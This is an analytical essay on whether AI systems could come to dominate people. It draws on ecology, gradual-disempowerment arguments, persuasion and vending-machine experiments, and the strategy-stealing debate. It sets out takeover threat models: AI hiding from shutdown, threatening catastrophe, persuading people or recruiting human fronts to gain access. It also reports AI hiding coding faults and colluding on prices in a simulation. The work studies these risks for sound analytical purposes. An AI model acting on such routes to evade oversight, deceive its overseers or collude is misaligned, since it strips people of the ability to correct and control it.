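In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, separately and together. Each did well alone, but when they shared a food supply, one outcompeted the other, and the other died out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. In the principle's usual form, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't coexist forever in constant conditions.

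But Gause also found a pair that coexisted, because one species fed mostly at the bottom of the tube and the other higher up. In a standard model of competition, stable coexistence requires that a few members of either species can multiply among an established population of the other. Suppose that the first species would level off at 1,000 individuals if it were alone, and the second at 800. Let *a* be the effect of one rival on a species' growth, compared with the effect of one more member of its own species. The first species can multiply among the second if 1,000 is more than 800*a*, and the second can multiply among the first if 800 is more than 1,000*a*.

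| *a* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both survive, with 800 of the first and 400 of the second |
| 0.9 | Only the first survives |
| 1.3 | Whichever is established first keeps the other out |

Coexistence therefore depends on species competing mainly with their own kind. AI systems that all need the same chips and electricity might be close to the second or third row. But Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because different users will want specialised ones, and specialisation would reduce *a*, which is a reason to expect several types to survive.

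New specialisms can also appear during competition. In one of the twelve bacterial populations that Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown since 1988, two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, partly because one uses what the other excretes.

Sometimes no single type is fittest, as with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that biologists have studied. One makes a poison, one is vulnerable to it and one is resistant. The poison-making strain kills the vulnerable strain, the resistant strain outgrows the poison-making one, and the vulnerable strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. All three survived on a flat plate, where each cell meets only its neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived in a shaken flask. As in Zanette's ring of competing agents, local competition protected types that would have lost if all had competed together.

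Luck matters most when a type is rare. Under standard assumptions, a single new mutant that leaves 2% more offspring than its rivals has only about a 4% chance of spreading. Otherwise its line dies out by chance while it is still small. With ten such mutants, the chance that at least one line survives is about one in three. An AI lineage with many backups could avoid much of this risk, but one that starts as a single weak system could not rely on its advantage.

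The type with the highest immediate fitness can also lose if its mutated offspring are much less fit. Harris describes this effect, which is known as "survival of the flattest". Fitness can be pictured as the height of a landscape where each place is a different design. On a narrow peak, most mutations produce bad designs, whereas on a broad one most offspring are nearly as good as their parents. In Harris's formula, with two traits that can vary, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports growth of 0.76 per generation. A peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide supports 1.36, so the lower peak wins. Experiments with viruses have found the same effect.

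For AI systems that design their own successors, Harris replaces the landscape with an endless branching tree of designs. Long-run success then depends on a geometric mean of average fitness across generations. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 4 and 1 would lose to one that stays at 2.2, because its geometric mean is only 2, even though its arithmetic mean is 2.5. Fitness need not rise in this model, but it does rise to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay the same. AI could plausibly meet the second condition, since copying software is easy.

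*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives another example. It simulates 512 people who use AI assistants and imitate more successful users. Each person's choice of model or general approach also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The mixture of choices fluctuates around an equilibrium, and no single type takes over.

One type may take over completely without any individual becoming dominant. *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium, is probably the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, with about 10^27 cells. No cell controls the others, and they compete with one another for light and nutrients.

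Copies of an AI might behave differently, because they could communicate and might share goals. If a million copies acted as one, their combined share would matter. But selection for copying doesn't guarantee that they would act as one. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave much less weight to the survival of a "fork" than to that of a "continuation".

### Would self-sufficient machines make the Earth uninhabitable?

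Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen take the selection argument much further. In their theory, which *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises, a self-sufficient system of machines would gradually evolve to expand itself until the Earth could no longer support biological life. The theory concerns what the machines' physical parts need, whatever goals they have. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Artificial general intelligence comes to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its own parts, so it can last without people.
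2. Parts wear out and the system replaces them, while its code and hardware keep changing. The system therefore contains a varying population of parts.
3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them. These variants become more common, whether or not anyone planned it.
4. No control system can detect and correct every such effect, so the ones it misses accumulate.
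5. Machines and living things need different conditions. We have to stay near room temperature, for example, whereas making hardware can require extreme heat and pressure.
6. Over time, the machinery changes the environment to suit itself, and eventually people can't survive.

Landry and Ellen conclude that the only way to be safe from such a system is never to build it.

The sixth step includes no estimate of how long the change would take. If it took a million years, people might have time to stop it, or something else might end the system first. Landry has estimated less than 500 years. He and Ellen argue that machine evolution would be fast because it could reuse existing software and standard parts, and because factories can reproduce hardware in days or months. These are reasons to expect it to be faster than biological evolution, but they don't establish a rate. A variant that starts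 as one part in a million and has a 1% advantage per generation needs about 1,400 generations to become half of the population. If a generation lasts a month, that takes about 115 years, or about 1,150 years if the advantage is 0.1%.

Error correction raises a similar problem for the fourth step. Digital systems can compare copies and repair damage, as in the earlier example with five sets of weights, so harmful variants might be extremely rare. Landry and Ellen reply that any filter also selects for variants it can't detect. That is true, but the filter doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier calculation, catching only 9% of the deceptive systems' successors in each generation was enough to cancel a 10% advantage. The theory depends on variants that nearly always escape detection, keep their advantage and arise often enough to spread, and the fact that filters are imperfect doesn't imply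 that such variants exist.

Another objection to the theory is that a single, well-coordinated system might also escape selection altogether. In essays published from 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that machines with nearly perfect copying would have almost no variation for selection to act on, and that design by an intelligent agent is much faster than selection anyway. Landry and Ellen answer that even one system consists of many parts, and that selection continues among them. They give the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reaches its next host, the cat, by making rats less afraid of cats, although a rat is far more complex than the parasite.

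Cancer is a good test of this reply, because it is selection among cells inside one body. It kills many animals, as Landry and Ellen would expect. But whales have far more cells than mice without having proportionally more cancer, so large systems can control internal selection for a long time. Whales' defences evolved over many generations in which worse-protected animals died. A single worldwide machine system would have no such history, so its designers would have to get its defences right without many failed systems to learn from.

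Life has changed the planet in a similar way before. Bacteria that released oxygen as waste transformed the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, probably killing many organisms that couldn't tolerate it. Selection favoured the oxygen producers because photosynthesis benefited them, and the damage to others was a side effect. Some of the older kinds still live in mud and animal guts. So the fifth and sixth steps are possible, but one type's expansion doesn't always remove every place where the others can live.

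### How competition could take control away from people

People could lose control long before machines became self-sufficient. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could cause this even if no AI system sought power and AI never made a sudden leap. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Workers can strike, consumers can shop elsewhere, and governments depend on taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence.

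The process starts with decisions that make sense for each firm. Suppose AI makes better and faster decisions about purchases or investments than managers do. A firm that requires human approval falls behind those that don't, so it drops the requirement or loses business. Investors prefer firms that can expand by copying software instead of training workers. People then have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI may soon replace, which makes firms depend on AI even more.

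Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and wages pay for much of it. If automation made wages a negligible part of income, as Trammell and Patel think it could, people would need another source of income to keep their influence as consumers. Governments could redistribute money, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that gained from automation could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

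Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people could grow richer while losing control. For example, if the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of spending fell from 100% to 5%, they could buy five times as much as before, but AI systems would direct the other 95%. In the absolute case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could no longer afford necessities.

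The practice of handing decisions to AI spreads because the firms and institutions that adopt it do better. Selection here acts more on firms and institutions than on AI systems, and the practice could spread through thousands of unrelated systems without any of them becoming dominant.

The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything, and on competition continuing to reward those who hand over control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt it. Competitive pressure also depends on rules that people can still change. If the law required every competitor to get human approval for certain decisions, a firm would lose nothing by keeping its managers. Firms in countries without the rule would still have an advantage, so the law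 would work best in markets where foreign competitors had to follow it too.

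## Does more capability keep bringing more power?

In these gradual scenarios, people give AI systems control because the systems do the work better. The persistence argument works only if greater capability brings greater control even when people resist, and keeps doing so as capability rises. The usual evidence for this is that humans came to dominate other animals.

### Why do humans dominate other species?

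Bostrom argues that humans owe their position to slightly better mental abilities than other animals, which let us build up knowledge and pass it on. Gorillas, for example, are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. If such a small advantage brought so much power, a much larger one might bring extreme power.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared did not bring similar power. An elephant's brain weighs about ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, yet elephants don't rule over mice. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to compare to us roughly as we compare to mice, but Davis asks whether it might instead compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse.

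Davis also doubts that speed matters much, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if people are willing to wait. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the time saved is the danger. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. No two animals differ nearly that much in thinking speed, so elephants and mice may be a poor guide to AI.

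But thinking is only part of most work. If experiments take up 1% of the time in a research project and can't be sped up, the project can finish at most 100 times faster, even if the thinking takes no time. If they take up 10%, the limit is ten times faster. MIRI accepts that a discovery might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Still, a hundredfold speed-up would be enormous, and a fast thinker might find ways to do fewer experiments.

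MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. That person might well gain dominant wealth and power without being more intelligent than the people around them, so the example is better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than for that of intelligence.

Accumulated knowledge is also the main alternative explanation of human dominance. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that our ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the difference in intelligence between one person and one chimpanzee. Human achievements have grown enormously since the scientific revolution, though our brains are the same as those of hunter-gatherers. Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on.

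We can't learn from this history what greater intelligence would have added, because knowledge and tools changed while human intelligence barely did. The cultural explanation also doesn't clearly favour people over AI. A child needs decades to learn what its parents know, while software can copy everything it has learned in minutes. However, people can use what AI discovers, whereas chimpanzees could never use the knowledge in our books.

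### How far ahead can intelligence see?

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. They doubt it would gain a similar advantage in strategies that take years to work, because the world is too unpredictable. Small uncertainties grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches a certain size. Making the initial error 1,000 times smaller extends the useful forecast by about 20 days, because the error needs about ten more doublings to reach that size. Making it a million times smaller extends the forecast by about 40 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds the same 20 days, so foresight grows very slowly with ability.

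The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that this reasoning fits systems that stay within a limited range, as the weather does, but technology and wealth have kept growing for centuries. An agent that can't predict the oil price in 2060 can still expect to be better off then if it owns more and has better tools. In the earlier example of two parties with irregular growth, the faster-growing one was much less likely to have lost share after a century than after a decade. The advantage grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so luck matters less in the long run.

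Barak answered that fairly simple rules capture the predictable part of the future, and that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise. If he is right, people can choose a rule such as "invest in better technology" about as well as an AI can. The advantage would then go to whoever carries out the rule better, and carrying it out mostly involves shorter tasks.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, agrees that AI will probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, but he thinks this might be enough to make it dangerous. In his view, most long-range planning is short-range thinking, such as reasoning about a plan and revising it, applied to a question about the distant future. Even an AI with ordinary strategic judgement could be dangerous if it were far better than people at short tasks such as hiding evidence or breaking into computers.

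Barak and Edelman also think it would be hard to train AI systems in long-range strategy. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only 0.004% get through 1,000. A system rewarded only at the end of a 1,000-step task would almost never have a success to learn from. Task horizons have grown quickly since 2022, so developers have found ways around part of this problem. But even the longest tasks in METR's tests are much shorter than a ten-year business strategy.

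### Do the most intelligent people rule?

If intelligence were the key to power, we might expect the most intelligent people to hold most of it. Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests to argue that they don't:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
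| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |

Doctors score higher than chief executives but earn a third as much. If the ability to process information determined who led successfully, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

Christiano considers this the weakest part of their case. Chief executives do score well above average, but they also need experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure. Boards also don't always choose the best candidate. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data, finds that men with higher scores run larger firms, although the effect is modest.

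A rough calculation shows that the table leaves this question largely open. Suppose the heads of large firms are the best 0.1% of people at running firms. Their average skill would then be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their test scores average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation between skill and score would be about 0.85/3.4, or 0.25. Each extra standard deviation on the test would predict a quarter of a standard deviation in leadership skill. If that relation held, an AI that scored 20 standard deviations above average on the test would be 5 above average as a leader, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. We don't know whether it would hold that far, because nobody scores that high.

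### Could people with AI tools keep up?

People could use other AIs to help them against a hostile one. Barak and Edelman compare a firm run by an AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They think the AI chief executive would have little advantage, if any. An AI adviser could explain how a decision would improve something people understand, such as market share. An AI chief executive might instead propose a strategy that made sense only as a whole, and the board would have to follow it for years before finding out whether it worked.

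Their own essay contains a counterexample from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams that paired people with chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Programs have since improved so much that the human partner is probably unnecessary. Business is much less orderly than chess, so human judgement may stay useful there for longer, though not necessarily forever.

Another problem Kosoy raised is that people have to tell their AI tools exactly what to do. Barak replied that hacking, at least, is a well-specified task, because experts already catalogue security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was a poor example. But she pointed out that proving software secure won't help if the attacker uses a hardware flaw the proof ignored, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify a defence against biological attacks.

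Christiano worries more about whether the tools would stay loyal. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code, rewarding it for results, and later discovers that it has been hiding faults. If the company penalises the cases it finds, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide faults where nobody will ever find them. Learning to hide them would give it a reason to care about the more distant future, even though the company only wanted good code. In 2022 Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods. One reply is that companies would have a strong reason to fix the problem, because a dishonest AI, like a dishonest accountant, would cost them money, but this applies only to dishonesty they eventually notice.

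He still agreed that AI probably wouldn't take over the world, and put the risk at around 10 to 20%. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that people couldn't match, so an argument that holds for most strategies still leaves some risk.

### Capability and permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, because a system's power depends on what people let it affect. They think people and organisations will most likely keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. People could keep control by monitoring systems, giving each one only the access it needs, and installing automatic cut-offs.

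This is a good objection to the assumption that a more capable system automatically controls more. The best reply is that a capable system may be able to get permission. People may grant it because the system is useful, and relax their checks over time, as Hendrycks expects. An AI might also talk people into granting it access, or steal a password. Kosoy suggests that it could act through a human front, since plenty of people would volunteer in return for money and status. But people can withdraw the permission they grant, at least until they depend too heavily on the system.

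Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people already do both about as well as the tasks allow.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments usually ask for the probability of an event and score the answer once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the chance of an event, given everything anyone could know, is *p*, and a forecaster answers *q*, the average score is

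p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. When *p* is 60%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.24 and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25, so skill hardly matters. When *p* is 95%, the scores are about 0.05 and 0.25. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, advises forecasters to spend their time on questions of middling difficulty, because effort does little to improve forecasts on very easy or nearly unpredictable ones.

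In late 2025, the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events, but the models were catching up. AI may have overtaken the human forecasters since. Even if it has, the formula limits how much further forecasts can improve. That limit could move if AI found useful information that people had overlooked.

Forecasting tournaments also leave out most of what makes a forecast useful for gaining power. The organisers choose the questions, and nobody changes plans because of a contestant's answer. Outside a tournament, a government that predicts an invasion can prevent it by reinforcing its border, or the invader can respond by attacking somewhere else. An agent also needs the means to act on its predictions.

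### Persuasion

Results on persuasion are much more favourable to AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first two, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the change relative to a chat about something unrelated, in percentage points:

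| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

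The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports MIRI's point that speed matters, even if people could understand every strategy the AI uses. It also undermines Barak and Edelman's doubts about social manipulation, which they illustrated with the difficulty of persuading a dog to give up a bone.

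In the last experiment, according to Clark, 18 professional canvassers and the AI asked participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI raised about 11 pence more per person, and Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

This evidence weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it. Giving away a few pence costs the donor something, but many people are glad to help children, so persuading a bank employee to transfer a million pounds would be a much harder test. The conversations also took place in writing, where AI's speed helps most, and participants had agreed to take part. In the policy experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and nobody argued the other side, whereas in a real campaign opponents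 could use AI too.

### Running a business

Running a business involves many decisions that affect one another, so it comes closer to the work of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

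In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The $63,000 estimate is for a machine without these rivals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The models could bargain and break agreements, but no court could punish them for fixing prices and no regulator could close them down.

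Running a real kiosk was harder than running a simulated one. Futurism describes an experiment in which one AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. Its customers were journalists, who could bargain with it and try to trick it. Claude Opus 4.6 later did well in the simulation, but we can't infer from that how it would have done in the newsroom.

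Newer models don't always make more money either. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, while appearing better aligned than several earlier Claude models. Perhaps more scrupulous behaviour reduced its profits, but the two findings could be unrelated. Performance over a year of selling snacks is also weak evidence of whether an AI could build a factory or keep its property if the government tried to take it.

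### Diminishing, proportional or all-or-nothing?

Economists often model contests with a formula that can represent each of these relations between capability and power. If an agent has capability *c* and its opponents together have capability *r*, its chance of winning is

P(win) = c^m / (c^m + r^m)

where *m* sets how strongly the result depends on capability. In some contests, we can read P(win) as the share of a prize instead.

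| Agent's capability compared with its opponents' | *m* = 0.5 (diminishing) | *m* = 1 (proportional) | *m* = 5 (close to a threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 24% | 9% | 0.001% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| Ten times | 76% | 91% | 99.999% |

A low *m* helps weak agents win occasionally but makes it hard for a strong one to win everything. A high *m* makes a small lead decisive but leaves an agent that is still behind with almost no chance. There is no agreed unit of capability, so we can't estimate *m* for most real contests, though we can say roughly which case they resemble.

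Forecasting seems to have diminishing returns, because errors can't fall below the level set by irreducible uncertainty. Persuasion seems to as well, at least in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the unrestricted AI wrote almost six times as many words per reply as the restricted one, and much faster, but changed opinions by only about 40% more. Further increases in speed would presumably help even less, because people can read only so fast.

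A vote can turn a gradual change in opinion into a sudden change in power. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people. Suppose a proposal has 40% support and needs 50% to pass. If the changes lasted and no supporters changed their minds, the AI would have to talk to about 35% of the opponents, while human persuaders who converted 30% of the people they talked to would have to reach about 56%. If either reached slightly fewer, the proposal would still fail.

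Hacking is probably closer to a threshold for each system, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't. But defenders also become more capable. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, partly because fixing one AI layer could protect many systems at once. He adds that attackers may adopt AI sooner, which would give them a short-term advantage. Christiano also thinks defenders could win in cybersecurity despite a large gap in capability, but he expects other weak points to be harder to protect.

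In business, whether more capability keeps bringing more power depends on whether the agent can expand. A better manager can't sell more from one vending machine than its customers will buy, so returns eventually diminish. If the manager can reinvest the profits in more machines, a small advantage can compound into a large one, as in the growth models. Returns would then be closer to proportional, or better, but expanding requires suppliers, premises and someone with the legal right to sign contracts.

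In physical production, greater capability may bring diminishing returns in power at first and much larger gains later. While people run the mines and factories, greater intelligence soon meets limits that thinking can't remove. But once AI systems are nearly self-sufficient, a modest further improvement in robots might bring a very large gain in power. Cotra and Lee disagree about when that could happen, and therefore about how long returns will keep diminishing.

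## Can rivals and majorities keep pace?

Even if greater capability keeps bringing more power, an agent won't gain an advantage over its rivals if they can use the same methods. The persistence argument therefore needs reasons why rivals couldn't use them and why the people who hold most of the world's resources wouldn't combine to stop the agent.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future if, for every strategy open to the AI, a group of people with similar resources had an analogous one that would gain them about as much influence. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be flexible, so that its holders can decide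 later what to use it for, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves available and an extra mark never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any mark and then use it too, and both players can't win. Christiano similarly expects people's AI systems to find good strategies by the same kind of reasoning, not by watching the unaligned AI and imitating it. If the unaligned AI could get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI could do so as well, and the money would go to someone else.

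Christiano relies on a proof by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each player in her model chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so if two players exchange actions, they also exchange shares. Suppose there are 100 players, one AI and 99 human groups, and the AI chooses randomly among several actions with certain probabilities. If each human group independently chooses with the same probabilities, all 100 players have the same expected share, so the AI can expect 1% and people can expect 99% in total. This is true whatever unknown facts about the world affect the result.

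The 99 groups don't have to cooperate, but they may get even more if they do. In another of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular action divide everything. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random. An outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the same one, and all the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the total. A minority has no such guarantee in general. Size can therefore be an advantage in itself, and an agent that starts small would lack it.

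A narrower majority may get less than its proportional share. A reader of Taylor's post pointed this out, and a game with five people shows how. Each person chooses red or blue, and everyone who chose the more popular colour pays £1 into a pot that the others share. Two allies choose one colour each. If the other three split two and one, three people pay £1 and two receive £1.50, so the allies gain a combined 50p and the majority of three loses a combined 50p. If the three all choose the same colour, they lose £3 in total.

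An expected share of 1% also doesn't guarantee the AI 1%. If the game gave everything to one player at random, the AI would have a 1% chance of dominating the world, and someone would certainly dominate it. Taylor's result allows for dominance, but it implies that an agent with 1% of the resources has at most roughly a 1% chance of it, however long the contest lasts, if the contest is symmetric and everyone else copies the agent's methods.

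Copying may be difficult even in a fair contest. The proof assumes that people know how the AI chooses its actions, and that the same action is equally useful to everyone. In reality, the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. Taylor suggests thinking of an action as a method for turning circumstances into a plan, but does not say how anyone could work out that method from another agent's behaviour.

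### Strategies that people can't copy

Christiano thinks the assumption is a plausible default, but he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers alignment the most important. If people don't know how to give very capable AI the goals they want, an unaligned AI can gain influence by building a more capable AI, but people can't use that strategy for their own ends.

Alignment also affects the starting shares. If developers have solved it, there may be few unaligned systems. If they haven't, most of the capable systems in use might be unaligned, and people might no longer have a majority of the resources that matter. The symmetry argument favours whoever holds the majority, which would then be the unaligned systems.

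People are also fragile in ways that software is not. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on, and people couldn't make the same threat. But they could threaten the chip factories and power plants that the AI needs, so people might have the advantage until AI becomes self-sufficient. Christiano thinks that, as an extreme measure, humanity could put some people into storage and revive them later, though he says this almost certainly won't be necessary.

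AI systems that do what a particular person wants have another weakness, because an opponent may be able to change that person's mind instead of defeating the system. AI was already more persuasive than expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so persuasion could matter well before any AI could win a war. People could limit the danger by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano expects them to find this much harder to accept than physical isolation.

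Agents with 1% of the world's resources could also threaten to destroy everything unless they received half. Those with the other 99% couldn't copy this threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. More generally, an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use strategies that are too risky for others.

A simple game shows how caution can be a handicap. Each of two parties values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. The reckless party also values the other's victory at 0, but the cautious party values it at 2, because at least the world would survive. The cautious party goes first. On its turn, a party can surrender, pass, or launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

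If the cautious party passes, the reckless one will attack, since 60% is better than 50%. The cautious party's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, compared with 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking and 2 from surrendering. So it surrenders, even though it has the same weapon as the reckless party and the first chance to use it.

Taylor's proof doesn't cover this game, because it assumes that the total is fixed. Ordinary competition can reduce the total too. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of resources, people have 99, and both can spend resources to claim a new region worth another 100. They divide the region in proportion to what they spend. If everyone spends everything, the AI gets only 1% of the region, but people end up with 99 units, the same as before. People do best by spending 9 units, which leaves them with 90 and gains them another 90. The AI spends its 1 unit and gets 10,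 so its share of everything rises from 1% to about 5%.

People in this example could have kept pace with the AI, but they were almost twice as well off letting it gain on them. They would give up less by keeping pace if claiming new territory took only a tiny fraction of anyone's resources, as some people expect it would with space probes.

Many copies of an AI may also coordinate more easily than people do. If the copies share one simple goal, they can agree on what counts as success, whereas people have to bargain over it. This advantage matters for strategies that work only on a large scale, but not for Taylor's 99 independent groups.

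### When people care less about the future

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI invests all of its 1% in gaining such influence and people invest a tenth of their 99%. The AI then contributes 1 of every 10.9 units invested, so it might end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage. His approximation counts only people's preferences about the long term. The AI then starts with about 9% and can expect to stay there, because people's long-term investments can grow as fast as its own.

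That is right if people set aside 9.9% of the world's resources and reinvest all the returns, but not if they decide again every year how much of their income to spend. At a return of 5%, the resources of an AI that reinvests all its income grow by 5% a year, while those of people who reinvest a tenth of theirs grow by 0.5%. The AI would go from 1% of all resources to half in about 100 years, much like a patient saver in Becker's model. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who discussed the assumption with Christiano, similarly says the advantage may not be one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time.

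Dai also calls Christiano's treatment of the problem "too glib", because people might wish, after careful thought, that they had given the long term much more weight. Even a single loss of influence could then deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano shares the concern that people may neglect the long-term future, and adds that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

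Dai's main objection is that an aligned AI that defers to its user's wishes also has to defer to the user's mistakes, and the user may be unable to understand a strategy as good as the unaligned AI's. Dai compares the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman program, who may see that the program is taking better positions but can do nothing about it except let another program make all the moves.

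Christiano replies that he imagines users telling their AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or just to gain influence that they could use later, rather than to start a car company. The AI could then use everything it knew. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspects that Christiano relies on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano says the narrow descriptions referred to steps in training, not to the AI that people would eventually use.

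This removes the apparent inconsistency, but someone still has to check that the AI has kept its user in control. Dai's objection is strongest where the user can't tell real control from a good imitation. He also points out that people might have to make some important decisions early. If so, waiting to decide until after gaining flexible influence could be too late.

Christiano also thinks a majority doesn't have to compete with a minority on equal terms, because the majority can stop the minority. People with 99% of the world's resources could shut down an unaligned AI long before it gained on them, if they could find it. An AI preparing a surprise attack would try to stay hidden, and people can't copy a first strike that has already succeeded. Stopping the AI also requires more cooperation than copying its strategy. In Taylor's proof each group can act alone, but a shutdown might need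 the governments and companies that hold the 99% to act together.

### How often have coalitions stopped a leader?

According to the standard balance-of-power theory in political science, no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because the others see the threat and respond. They can form alliances, build up their own forces, or copy the leader's methods. Most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe.

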